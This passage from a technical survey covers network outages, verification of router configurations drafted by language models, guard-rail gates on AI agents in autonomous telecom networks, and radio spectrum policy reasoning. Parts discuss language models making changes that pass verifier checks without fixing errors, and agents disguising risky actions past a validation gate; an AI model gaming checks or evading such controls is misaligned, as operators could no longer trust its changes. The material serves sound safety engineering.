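Some of these outages lasted longer because engineers needed the failed network to repair it. Rogers' management network, which engineers use to reach routers remotely, ran over the core network that had crashed, so they could not read the routers' error logs and took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had also made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one. Many staff could not phone each other until Rogers sent them SIM cards from other carriers.

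At Facebook, both the normal and backup ways of reaching the data centres failed, and the loss of DNS disabled many of the tools for investigating outages. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed them. Many of Amazon's repair tools relied on the Enactor, the program that had failed.

A verifier can remove every core router from the model and check whether engineers can still connect to each router's management port. At Rogers, this check could have revealed that management access depended on the core network. Fixing that dependence wouldn't have prevented the outage, but it could have shortened it. Other dependencies, such as staff phones and locked buildings, don't appear in router configurations.

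Reversing a configuration change may not fully restore service. When Cloudflare went back to its previous configuration, traffic quickly recovered, but only to about 77% of its normal level, because roughly 23% of its edge servers had already removed settings they needed. Engineers had to restore those settings.

### The hindsight problem

Each violated property in the table is easy to name after the outage, but engineers would have had to choose it beforehand from a vast number of possible failures. Facebook regularly practised losing a data centre or a whole region, but had never simulated losing its backbone. Optus had rehearsed the loss of Western Australia but not of its entire network, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*. Amazon's engineers had considered that an older plan might replace a newer one and judged this harmless. They had not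 imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

A rule based on the last outage is not enough to prevent the next one. After the Rogers outage, a reasonable rule would have been that every important router must limit the number of routes it accepts. The edge routers at Optus already had such a limit, and it caused them to disconnect.

An engineer can specify that a change may affect only certain routes without predicting how the network might fail. Checking the changes against this kind of specification would have flagged the errors at both Rogers and Cloudflare, which is the main reason to think verification would have prevented those outages. It would have been less useful at Optus, where the routes changed because of another company's maintenance, or in Microsoft's 2023 outage, where the harm occurred before the routers finished recomputing their routes.

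A fairer test of verification would use only specifications that operators had written before each outage. Outside researchers could then run the failed changes through a verifier and see which ones it rejected, but operators would have to release the specifications and the configurations.

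## Configurations written by language models and checked by verifiers

Unlike a solver-based synthesizer, a language model doesn't need a formal specification or a model of every command it may use, so an engineer can describe a change in ordinary words and get a draft for almost any router. The draft may be wrong, but a verifier can catch many of the mistakes before anyone installs it.

### The generate-and-check loop

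Suppose the operator of the diamond network asks a language model to stop the outside neighbour from drawing away traffic for the servers. A full version of the loop has these steps:

1. The language model translates the request into a formal specification: packets for 10.2.0.0/24 never leave through the outside neighbour.
2. It drafts a configuration, in this case a filter for B.
3. A parser checks the syntax of each line.
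4. A verifier checks the filter on its own. B should reject every announcement inside 10.2.0.0/24.
5. The verifier checks the specification on the whole network.
6. If any check fails, a short program turns the result into a message, such as "B accepts 10.2.0.128/25 but should reject it", and the language model tries again. After a set number of failures, an engineer takes over.

The operator has to trust the specification, the verifier's parser, router model and assumptions about the environment, and the software that installs the approved text. The operator doesn't have to trust the draft or the program that writes the messages, because a misleading message only wastes an attempt. The check in step 4 can also contain errors if step 5 covers the whole specification, since step 4 is mainly there to give more precise feedback.

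The specification is hard to trust here because the language model writes it. *NetInspector* (2026) describes a system that treats the translated policy as untrusted and checks it against the network's security rules. This check can catch a dangerous policy, but not a safe one that differs from what the operator asked for. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that users must check the specification themselves, because only they know what they meant. It therefore proposes specifications that read almost like ordinary language.

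### Early tests with GPT-4

In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried most of this loop with GPT-4. They could not yet call the model from a program, so they pasted each automatically generated message into the chat by hand.

One task was to translate a Cisco router's configuration into Juniper's language. The original configuration served as the specification. Batfish checked the syntax, and Campion, a tool that compares two configurations, looked for differences in behaviour. GPT-4 corrected most errors after an automatic message, although it sometimes reintroduced old ones. Two kinds of error were harder:

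- The Cisco configuration matched prefixes of 24 bits or more, but GPT-4 often left out the condition on length. Its attempts to add the condition sometimes used invalid syntax.
- The translation passed extra routes from other protocols into BGP. GPT-4 usually changed nothing until a researcher named the missing condition.

The other task involved seven routers in a star. A customer connected to the central router, and each of the other routers connected to a different internet provider. The customer and each provider had to be able to reach each other, but no provider was allowed to reach another through this network. The plan was for the central router to tag each provider's routes and, when announcing routes to a provider, leave out any that carried another provider's tag.

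GPT-4 listed all these tags in one filter rule, so the rule matched only routes that carried every tag. No route did, so the filter would have dropped nothing. Batfish found a counterexample, but GPT-4 could not correct the filter until a researcher explained that each tag needed its own rule.

Feedback about the whole network worked badly. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the overall policy and a packet that violated it, GPT-4 kept switching between incorrect strategies. They had more success with a separate policy for each router, because each feedback message could then point to a particular filter. Finally, they simulated the whole network in Batfish to check that the local policies produced the right result.

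Both tasks ended with configurations that passed the checks. The translation took about 20 automatic corrections and two human ones, and the star network took 12 automatic and two human. Mondal and colleagues call the ratio of automatic to human corrections "leverage", which was about 10 for the translation and 6 for the star network. Leverage measures how much work the verifier saves, not how good the language model is, since a model that made no mistakes would need no automatic corrections.

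### How far error rates have moved

*NetConfEval* (Wang, Scazzariello et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark with four tasks: translating requirements into formal specifications, turning them into function calls, writing routing algorithms, and generating router configurations from documentation. GPT-4-Turbo was almost always right on simple translations but did worse on complex requirements, according to *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026). The researchers' summary, *NetConfEval accepted at CoNEXT 2024* (KTH), reports that small models could translate requirements but only larger ones could write code to control a network.

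Two years later, *Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on problems from the same benchmark. The model translated 99.2% of 500 requests correctly and made no mistakes in judging whether each of 500 sets of requirements contained a contradiction. It solved only four of the eight routing-code problems, though eight is too few for a precise estimate.

*NetAgentBench* (2026) criticises NetConfEval for scoring configurations by comparing text. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (Politis, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Two sets of Cisco commands that turn on OSPF on the same four interfaces had a text similarity of only about 0.55, where 1 means identical.

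Politis instead installed the generated configurations on six emulated routers and compared their routing tables with the correct ones. The routers formed two networks, each running OSPF, with BGP between them. GPT-5.3 produced a fully working configuration from a single prompt and a diagram. Gemini 3 Flash's configuration passed OSPF routes into BGP but not BGP routes into OSPF, so four routers could not reach the other network. With Mistral Medium 3's configuration, every router lacked five of six routes. However, the prompt never said that every router had to reach both networks, so the test partly measured whether the models inferred that requirement.

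Models also do well on small, precisely specified tasks. *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation* (Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on structured descriptions of switch ports and interfaces to configure. Of 667 valid runs, 98.2% were correct. Of the 12 errors, 11 were on Huawei equipment and 11 were omissions. Three other language models judged the answers by vote, so the 98.2% figure is weaker evidence than a verifier's check would be.

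Large networks are much harder to repair. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) presents Cornetto, a set of 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 routers and up to eight faults each. The average network has about 16,000 lines of configuration, of which the faults affect about 50. Each language model had to propose a complete repair without testing it, and Batfish then checked the result. GPT-5.2 did best but fully repaired only 25.5% of the networks. Claude Opus 4.5 fully repaired 24.3% and broke fewer requirements that had previously held.

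These tests differ too much to show a single trend. On short translations and small configurations, the best models now make errors in about 1% to 2% of cases. On large repairs, the best model in the test failed about three times out of four. Companies have since released stronger models, so current error rates are probably lower.

### Where a new rule goes

A language model can write a correct rule that has the wrong effect because of its position. Suppose B applies this policy to the routes it announces to its outside neighbour, using the first rule that matches:

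```
1. reject routes that started in network 32
2. reject prefixes inside 10.0.0.0/8
3. accept routes with local preference 300
   reject everything else
```

The operator wants to add a rule that accepts routes for 100.0.0.0/16, or for parts of it with prefixes of up to 23 bits, if they carry the tag 300:3. The rule also sets the route's metric, a number that the neighbour can use to compare routes, to 55. The new rule can go in four positions. No route can match both it and rule 2, so the positions just above and just below rule 2 are equivalent. The other choices matter:

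- Above rule 1, the new rule accepts tagged routes that started in network 32. Below it, B rejects them.
- Above rule 3, the new rule sets the metric to 55 on tagged routes with local preference 300. Below it, B accepts them with their old metric.

The request doesn't say which behaviour the operator wants, so no language model could reliably choose the right position. This example is based on one from Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*. Their tool, Clarify, asks GPT-4 to write the new rule on its own, along with a short formal specification for the operator to read. Batfish checks the rule against the specification. Clarify then uses Batfish to find a route that two positions would treat differently, such as this one:

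```
prefix 100.0.0.0/16, started in network 32, tag 300:3
option 1: accept, with metric 55
option 2: reject
```

The operator picks an option. When many rules overlap, the method starts with the middle one and rules out half the remaining positions with each answer, so about seven questions would be enough for 100 rules.

Overlaps are common, although their frequency varies between networks. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of 237 access control lists and 140 of 800 route policies had overlapping rules. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access control lists contained overlapping rules with opposite actions, but only two of 169 route policies had overlaps. The cloud figures exclude routers from some manufacturers because Batfish could not read their configurations.

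The researchers used Clarify to build the route policies for three routers in an artificial network. This took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions to the user. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt, which it had not done in the 2023 study. This suggests that smaller tasks, like better models, can reduce errors. However, the network was simple, and *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls the work "only a toy demonstration". The prototype compares only the top and bottom positions and cannot change or delete existing rules.

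### Agents that test their own drafts

*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (Qi, Yu and Huang, 2025) automates the loop with an emulated network. GraphCue represents the requested network as a graph and uses a small neural network to find the solved example with the most similar network. The language model receives that example's configuration and a list of constraints. GraphCue runs the draft in containers and checks whether interfaces work, neighbouring routers have connected and selected endpoints can reach each other. It adds any failures to the next prompt.

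With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system passed 54% of 628 test cases within five attempts and 88.2% within 20. The pass rate after 20 attempts fell to 71.8% without the solved example and to 53.8% without the structured prompt. With GPT-4o, the full system passed 91.6%. These models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably need fewer attempts.

*CEGS* (2025) also starts from examples, which it finds in equipment manuals and adapts to the network's layout. It generated correct configurations for a network of 1,094 devices without human help. CEGS gets part of its reliability from a solver, because it uses NetComplete to fill in the templates.

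Other agents type commands into running routers and look at the results, as an engineer would. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 480 tasks in emulated networks, with at most 20 turns per task. Hidden tests then checked the network's behaviour. The best agent, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 85.2% of the tasks, while the smallest model passed under 10%. In about 12% of its runs, the best agent reached a correct configuration but used up its turns before submitting it. Weaker agents sometimes failed because they did not know the right commands. One tried to combine RIP routes with a method meant for BGP or OSPF, which also disturbed other routing settings.

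Access to a verifier during the task makes repairs safer but not always more complete. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, let agents explore Cornetto's networks and edit the configurations step by step, with and without feedback from Batfish. The table shows the share of requirements the agent restored and the share it newly broke, both out of all requirements violated at the start or newly broken.

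| Model | Batfish feedback | Restored | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Asadli and colleagues suggest that feedback made GPT-5 mini more cautious about editing. Each agent had only 30 steps, so steps spent on verification also left fewer for repairs. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini the whole problem at the start, so that it didn't have to search for files, it restored 49.1% and still broke only 1.3%.

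Many operators don't want to send their configurations to an outside AI company. In *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025) run small, specially trained models on the operator's own computers and check their output in a loop. This took 1 to 5 minutes per request, compared with 5 to 7.5 minutes for their earlier system. Masood and Nofal combine the answers of seven small models and send a request to GPT-5.5 only when the local answer looks unreliable. On translation, this kept 83% of requests inside the company, but accuracy fell from 99.2% to 93.8%.

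### What a pass leaves open

A verifier checks a configuration against a formal specification, so a wrong configuration may pass if the request was mistranslated into that specification. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models write formally valid specifications more than 90% of the time but often get the meaning wrong, and that no existing method can prove such a translation correct. Simple checks help, but they miss some errors. Masood and Nofal checked that each place and prefix in a translation appeared in the request and that the number of rules was about right, and 5.6% of the translations accepted on this basis were wrong.

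Omissions are especially dangerous because a verifier cannot report a violation of a requirement it never received. In *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods for Intent-Driven Optical Network Design* (2025), a language model sometimes left out a whole requirement when it was worded vaguely, as in "reasonable latency". *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) investigates whether a model's uncertainty can be used to identify risky translations before they reach the verifier.

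A specification may translate the request faithfully and still be too weak, which can also happen with a solver-based synthesizer. The specification in step 1 would accept a draft that shut down B's connection to the outside neighbour, unless the operator also required all other routes to stay the same or wrote a design in Axiom that included the connection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their tests, which check for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it, so an agent could pass while leaking routes to another network.

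GPT-5.3's successful configuration in Politis's test shows how much the specification matters. Its border routers connect the two networks by passing all BGP routes into OSPF. This was harmless with four outside routes, but on a router with the full internet routing table, the same commands could cause a flood like the one at Rogers, which a reachability check might also have missed.

The verifier may also ignore some of the commands in the draft. Hè and Apostolaki point out that a mistake in a verifier's parser silently introduces an error into every answer. In their 2023 study, Mondal and colleagues sensibly treated Batfish's parsing warnings as errors. But Batfish doesn't support many commands that production routers use, so rejecting every draft that triggers a warning could block most changes. A compromise is to reject a draft only if it adds or alters a line that the verifier doesn't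 model.

When an AI writes both the configuration and the verifier's model, as in the work of Protogeros and colleagues on self-evolving verifiers, it could misunderstand a command in the same way in both. Liu and colleagues used a language model to write their tests, but they ran the tests on emulated routers, partly to avoid this problem.

Repeated attempts make all these gaps more important. Suppose each draft is correct with probability p, and wrong but able to pass with probability g. If the attempts are independent and the loop stops at the first pass, the probability that an accepted draft is wrong is

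g / (p + g).

The table compares two invented language models that use the same verifier.

| | Correct (p) | Wrong but passes (g) | Accepted within 20 attempts | Accepted drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 50% | 1% | Almost 100% | 2% |
| Weaker model | 5% | 1% | 71% | 17% |

The weaker model's chance of getting a wrong draft accepted rises from 1% with one attempt to about 12% with 20. The loop hides much of the difference between the two models, because the weaker one still usually produces a draft that passes.

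Real attempts aren't independent, since the language model gets information about the checks from each message. It may then correct the underlying mistake, or make a change that passes the checks without fixing it. The experiments by Asadli and colleagues can't show how often the second happens, because the same verifier gave the feedback and the final score.

NetConfArena gives some indirect evidence, because its agents used their own diagnostic commands to decide when to submit and never saw the final tests. About 4% of the configurations submitted by the best agent were wrong, compared with 83% for the smallest model with extended reasoning turned on.

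If a verifier covers the complete specification and its model matches the routers, g is zero and retries do no harm. Otherwise, an operator can limit the number of attempts and run a second, independent check, such as an emulator, on the accepted draft. If the draft fails the second check, the result should go to an engineer and not back into the loop, because further retries would select for drafts with errors that both checks miss.

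## Checks on automated changes to running networks

Operators increasingly use software to install configurations that have passed their checks on routers already carrying traffic. In an intent-based network, the operator states a goal, such as keeping every link below its capacity, and software chooses the settings. The software runs in a loop, measuring the network, deciding on a change and making it. itecspec's *Concepts and background*, which reproduces a standard for mobile networks, defines intent handling to include reporting whether the network met the goal. If the loop runs without human approval, engineers often call the network self-driving or autonomous.

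Suppose a controller for the diamond network can set the share of traffic that A sends through B. Every minute, it reads the load on each link and moves some traffic to the less busy path. An engineer could review a new cost for the link A-B, but not a new split every minute. Controllers in real networks can make many more changes. T-Mobile's technology chief said that the company's autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

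### What the autonomy levels measure

TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, grades automation from 0 to 5. The table paraphrases the definitions in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024).

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Helps with monitoring, while people do the rest |
| 1 | Carries out specific, repetitive subtasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Runs closed loops for particular equipment under fixed rules |
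| 3 | Adjusts some parts of the network as conditions change, under programmable policies |
| 4 | Predicts problems and runs closed loops across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Runs closed loops for all services, throughout their lifecycle |

Estimates of how far operators have automated their networks differ widely. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, and TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In an Accenture study cited by Fierce Network, 79% of operators were at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum found its own scoring tool too subjective.

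Announcements of Level 4 autonomy sound more advanced because each covers only one kind of operation in one part of a network. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) gives the example of NBN Co in Australia, whose system predicts when weather will disrupt its fixed wireless service, applies a fix and can roll it back. TM Forum had reported 40 validations for 17 operators by June 2026, and it awarded more than 35 in November, according to *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (TeleSemana, 2026).

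A validation can rest on material that the operator supplies, though it is still better evidence than a press release. The operator Globe claimed a score of 3.41 for handling faults in its radio network, and TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) reduced this to 3.23. The reviewer found that Globe's software didn't turn stated goals into targets or check whether it had met them. Power failures carried 70% of the weight, yet the reviewer accepted, without seeing a concrete example, that the software carried out repairs for them automatically. In March 2026, TM Forum agreed with CAICT, a Chinese research institute, to validate Level 4 on live networks, which Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026) describes as the first partnership of its kind.

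China Mobile says it is upgrading 21 kinds of operation to Level 4 and dynamically schedules almost 300 terabits per second of internet traffic. These figures come from an executive's speech, reported in Developing Telecoms' *China Mobile’s EVP Li Huidi*, and don't include how often the automation makes a harmful change.

Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analysed results from 45 operators, most of which had scored themselves. Network change management had an average score of 1.9, compared with 3.9 for energy efficiency. Bain attributes the low score to old management systems and to networks with equipment from several makers, both of which also make verification difficult.

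The levels measure how much work people have handed over to software, not how safely the software does it. None of the eight capabilities on Globe's score sheet covers independent checks of each change. People still make many of the decisions. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes AI agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and calls execution without human intervention a longer-term ambition.

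### Before, during and after a change

| When | Check | Time available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Verify the proposed configuration | Minutes or hours for a planned change, under a second for a fast controller | Errors in the specification or the model |
| During | Change a few devices first and limit the rate of change | Minutes to days | Faults that spread immediately, or appear only when the last device changes |
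| After | Compare measurements with the specification and roll back | As little as possible, because users may already be losing traffic | Faults that need a link failure or outside announcement that hasn't happened yet |

Checking before a change is the only way to prevent all of the harm. Hoyan's check of Alibaba's network takes about ten minutes, which is fine for planned maintenance but too slow for a controller that acts every minute. The operator can instead verify a whole range of actions in advance. If A sends a share s of its 12 Gbit/s through B, the two paths carry 12s and 12(1 − s). Neither exceeds 10 Gbit/s as long as

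1/6 ≤ s ≤ 5/6.

The controller can then choose any split in this range without another check, until the traffic or the links change.

Frequent changes also need specifications that are easy to write. Xu and colleagues argue that the effort of writing one should ideally be proportional to the size of the change, not the size of the network. An automated system could attach a short specification like Rela's to each request.

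A staged rollout can reveal errors in the verifier's model, because the first few routers run the real software. But redundancy can hide a fault. Suppose a new configuration makes a router stop advertising its link to D, and the operator installs it on B first. At night, when users send only 8 Gbit/s, A sends all of it through C and nobody notices. The operator then installs the configuration on C, and A loses its last path to D. Checking after the first stage that A still had a route through B would have caught the mistake. A staged rollout also doesn't protect against a change that spreads at once, like the command that caused Microsoft's 2023 outage.

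Limits on the rate of change give people time to react, but they slow repairs. With a limit of five changes a minute across the whole network, T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna adjustments would have taken 100 hours. A separate limit for each area would still stop an agent from changing every cell in a town at once, without holding up repairs elsewhere.

Checks after a change can detect errors that neither the model nor the specification covers, if those errors have visible effects. If the controller in the diamond reads link loads once a minute and needs ten seconds to restore the old split, a bad change can last up to 70 seconds. Rolling back is harder if the change has cut off the path the controller uses to reach the router. Some routers, including Juniper's, can therefore restore the old configuration automatically if they don't receive confirmation within a set time. If a link has failed since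 the change, the old configuration may no longer be safe, so a rollback may need its own check.

### Guard Rail Validation

In September 2026, TM Forum urged operators to limit AI agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026), which appeared in July, had already proposed a detailed way to do this. It describes a gate between an agent's decisions and the network, with stricter checks for riskier decisions.

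Sharma's main example is an energy-saving agent that tries to switch off a mobile cell with no traffic. The agent doesn't take into account that this cell provides the area's only emergency coverage. Measurements taken after the shutdown might not reveal the mistake until someone tried to make an emergency call.

The gate scores each decision on six scales and multiplies each score by a weight:

| Scale | Range | Weight | Score for the cell |
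|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the network the action affects | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action, from reading data to shutting down | 0–4 | 1 | 3 |
| Importance of the service | 1–4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| How independently the agent acts | 0–2 | 1 | 2 |
| How hard the action is to reverse | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Suspicious pattern in recent decisions | 0–2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The total is 1 + 3 + (1.5 × 4) + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13, out of a possible 21. The total determines the check:

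- **0 to 4 (low):** the action goes ahead and the gate logs it.
- **5 to 8 (medium):** the gate compares the action with fixed bounds, such as a range for transmit power, a maximum of five handover policy changes a minute or a minimum number of cells in an area.
- **9 to 12 (high):** an independent validator has to agree.
- **13 or more (critical):** by default, two of three validators have to agree. For emergency services, all of them do.

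In the example, one validator approves the action because the cell has no traffic, but the other two reject it because coverage would be lost, so the gate blocks it.

The score of 13 was only just critical. If the operator had classed the action as immediately reversible, the score would have been 12 and the gate would have required only one validator. If that validator had been the one that checked only traffic, the cell would have been switched off. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another level, and recommends first calibrating the gate in a logging-only mode.

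The gate has some protection against compromised agents. It looks up the type of each action itself, so an agent can't disguise a shutdown as a request to read data. It also checks for agents that repeatedly reverse a setting and for several agents changing the same setting at once.

None of these checks is a formal proof that the network will meet a specification, and Sharma says the framework provides no such guarantee. The bounds check can determine exactly whether a cell's power is within the permitted range, but it can't establish that nearby phones still have coverage. The risk score and the pattern detection depend on thresholds that the operator chooses. A validator may be a set of rules, a lookup of the network's state or another machine learning model, and the reliability of its agreement depends on the method it uses.

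An operator could use a network verifier as one of the validators, but majority voting would then be a bad rule because two machine learning models could outvote a verifier that had found a counterexample. It would be safer to let the verifier veto any change that violates the specification.

The proposal has other gaps. A setting passes the bounds check if the operator hasn't defined bounds for it. The proposal is inconsistent about what happens when validators are unavailable. In one passage, high-risk decisions go to the operator, while in another, the framework falls back on the bounds check. For controllers that have to act very quickly, only the bounds check runs before the action, and the search for suspicious patterns runs afterward. Sharma hasn't tested the framework on a network, so nobody knows how many harmful actions it would stop or how many useful ones it would block.

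### Safety filters on learned controllers

A controller that learns by trial and error to maximise a score, such as average throughput, may behave badly in situations that were rare in training. A safety filter checks each action before it takes effect and changes it if necessary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two forms of filter. When the controller chooses from a list, the filter removes the unsafe options. When it chooses a quantity, the filter replaces an unsafe value with a safe one.

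In the diamond, a learned controller might output a split that sends 95% of the traffic through B, which would put 11.4 Gbit/s on links that can carry only 10. The filter would reduce the share to 5/6. This prevents overload as long as users send at most 12 Gbit/s. If traffic could rise to 15 Gbit/s before the next measurement, the safe range for B's share would shrink to between 1/3 and 2/3. If a link failed, no split would be safe, so the operator would also need a fallback, such as dropping the least important traffic.

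Other filters use thresholds without this kind of justification. The textbook's sample code sends at least 55% of traffic over the more reliable of two links whenever delays are too long or too variable. The rule is sensible, but the code doesn't show that 55% is enough to bring the delays back within their limits.

*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how a filter affected controllers for a group of drones. The drones had to stay 30 metres apart and reliably exchange the messages they use to avoid each other. The controller's behaviour became stable by training episode 2,000 with the filter, compared with about 4,000 for the same method without it. An ordinary learning method reached peaks of nearly 70 Mbit/s, but only while repeatedly violating the constraints.

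The drones had no distance violations once training had converged, but the filter enforced only the physical constraint. The controller learned to deliver messages reliably through penalties during training, so reliable delivery was observed only under the tested conditions and is not guaranteed.

### Conflicts between controllers

Two controllers that are each safe alone can cause a failure together. Suppose one controller switches off lightly used links to save energy, and another does so for maintenance. At night, with 8 Gbit/s of traffic, the first tries to switch off link A-B and the second tries to switch off link A-C. A verifier that checks each change only against the current network will approve both, because the other path has enough capacity, but the two changes together disconnect A.

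Such conflicts are a practical concern in Open RAN, a set of standards for combining mobile network equipment from different makers. Small control programs called xApps, often from different developers, adjust the same radio network. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two xApps request incompatible changes to the same setting. In an implicit conflict, they change different settings in ways that interfere with each other's goals. For example, one xApp might reduce a cell's power to save energy while another moves more users to that cell.

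Guard Rail Validation detects only direct conflicts, so it would miss the conflict between switching off A-B and switching off A-C. One solution is to send all changes through a single verifier that checks them one at a time, taking into account every change it has already approved. It would approve switching off A-B and then reject switching off A-C.

Checking an automated change works when the property is clear and the model can predict it, as with reachability. Radio performance is harder to predict. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) finds that existing systems either react to conflicts after deployment or try to prevent them, and that the preventive systems can't verify that the remaining performance loss is tolerable. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) resolves direct conflicts using a digital twin, a simulated copy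 of the network, and accounts for how closely the twin matches the real network.

### Approvals based on old information

A single controller can cause the same disconnection if the network changes after the check. Suppose that at 2:00, when all four links are up, the verifier approves switching off A-C. B-D fails at 2:05. At 2:10, the controller switches off A-C and A loses its last path to the servers, even though the verifier's answer was correct at 2:00. Amazon's 2025 outage began with a similar mistake, when a delayed program installed an old plan without repeating its check.

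*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a remedy for AI agents that manage computer infrastructure. The program that applies a change first compares the live system with the state the approval was based on. In the diamond, approval to switch off A-C would depend on A-B and B-D being up and on traffic staying below 10 Gbit/s. Checking these three conditions takes far less time than verifying the whole network again, so the controller can do it immediately before the change.

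A link can still fail just after this last check. To cover that case, the verifier can require that A would still reach the servers if any one further link failed. It would then reject switching off A-C, or any other link in the diamond, even at 2:00 with every link working. The operator would have to give up saving energy this way or build a third path.

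## Machine-checkable rules for sharing radio spectrum

On a wired network, two traffic flows compete only if routers send both over the same link, and the forwarding tables show when that happens. Radio signals spread out and add up at every receiver in range, and the strength of each signal there depends on distance, hills, buildings and weather. No table records these strengths, so a verifier for spectrum decisions needs a model of how radio waves travel, which gives only estimates.

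### Adding up interference

The power that a receiver gets from a transmitter is P × G / L. P is the transmit power, G is the combined gain of the two antennas in each other's direction, and L is the path loss, the factor by which the signal weakens on the way. A set of transmitters on one channel passes the check if, at every protected receiver,

P₁G₁/L₁ + P₂G₂/L₂ + ... ≤ T,

where T is the protection limit.

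Engineers usually express these quantities in decibels (dB). Adding 10 dB multiplies a power by 10, and adding 3 dB roughly doubles it. A power in dBm is relative to one milliwatt (mW), so 30 dBm is one watt. For a single signal, the formula becomes a sum, P + G − L, but to combine several signals, the verifier has to convert their powers back to milliwatts before adding them.

Suppose two transmitters each send at 30 dBm, with no antenna gain and a path loss of 130 dB. Each signal arrives at −100 dBm, or 10⁻¹⁰ mW, so the total is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ mW, or −97 dBm. If the limit on total received power is −98 dBm, each transmitter passes alone but the pair fails. A verifier that handles requests one at a time must therefore include the power from every transmitter it has already approved. If both transmitters reduce their power by 1.1 dB, the pair passes.

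An error in the assumed path loss can make the verifier give the wrong result. Suppose only one transmitter is on, and the real loss is 125 dB instead of 130 dB. The verifier calculates a received power of −100 dBm and approves the transmission, but the signal arrives at −95 dBm, twice the permitted power. If the assumed loss is too low, the verifier can reject transmissions that are within the limit. For example, if both transmitters are on and the real losses are 135 dB, the total received power is only −102 dBm, but the verifier rejects the pair.

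### Policies that a radio can reason about

In the 2000s, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called XG (neXt Generation) to develop radios that find unused frequencies and leave them when the usual users return. Manufacturers normally build spectrum rules into a radio's software, so a rule change can require new software and a new certification. XG's researchers instead wrote the rules as separate policies that a radio could load while running.

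Wilkins, Denker and colleagues (2007), in *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios*, present a language for such policies called CoRaL. Its rules either allow or disallow transmissions under stated conditions. In simplified form, three of their examples are:

```
allow if     frequency is between 5180 and 5250 MHz
disallow if  local time is between 08:00 and 10:00
allow if     strongest sensed signal ≤ −80 dBm AND transmit power ≤ 10 mW
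```

Before transmitting, the radio's control software sends a request to a program called the policy reasoner. The request gives the frequency, the power and evidence such as sensor readings. The reasoner can approve the request, refuse it, or return conditions under which it would approve, such as a lower power. The radio is allowed to transmit only if the reasoner derives permission from the policies in time. If a policy is missing or the calculation is too slow, the radio loses a chance to transmit but causes no interference.

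XG radios had to be able to leave a channel within 50 milliseconds. With more than 50 policies loaded, the reasoner handled about 200 requests a second on a laptop, or about 5 milliseconds each.

The reasoner keeps no record of earlier requests. Wilkins and colleagues chose this design because a program with memory would be much harder for regulators to verify. They also expected regulators to certify the reasoner and each policy once, separately from the radios. The radio has to supply every fact about its surroundings, so the reasoner can give a wrong answer if those facts are wrong or incomplete. For example, a radio in a valley may sense nothing on a channel that people are using over the hill. The listen-before-talk rule above also covers only one radio's transmission, so it could let both transmitters in the earlier example go ahead.

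A policy can also contain mistakes. *Demonstration of a Policy Engine for Spectrum Sharing* (Denker, Elenius and colleagues, 2007) describes a rule that permits certain frequencies during a special event, in one region, and only if the radio senses no signal above −95 dBm. The printed code joins the event and region conditions with "or" instead of "and", so even a reasoner that applies the code correctly would approve transmissions anywhere during a special event and at any time in that region.

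DARPA demonstrated XG at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia in August 2006. Pairs of XG radios travelled through an area where older radios were operating, and changed channels quickly enough to leave them unaffected. According to Denker and colleagues, the XG radios used a simpler reasoner from the Shared Spectrum Company, with a less expressive language, while the CoRaL reasoner ran on recorded sensor data. The demonstration was therefore not a field test of CoRaL. The company later tested its software on standard military radios in the Arizona desert, according to Microwave Journal's *Shared Spectrum Successfully Demonstrates Military Radios*.

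### What became of policy reasoning

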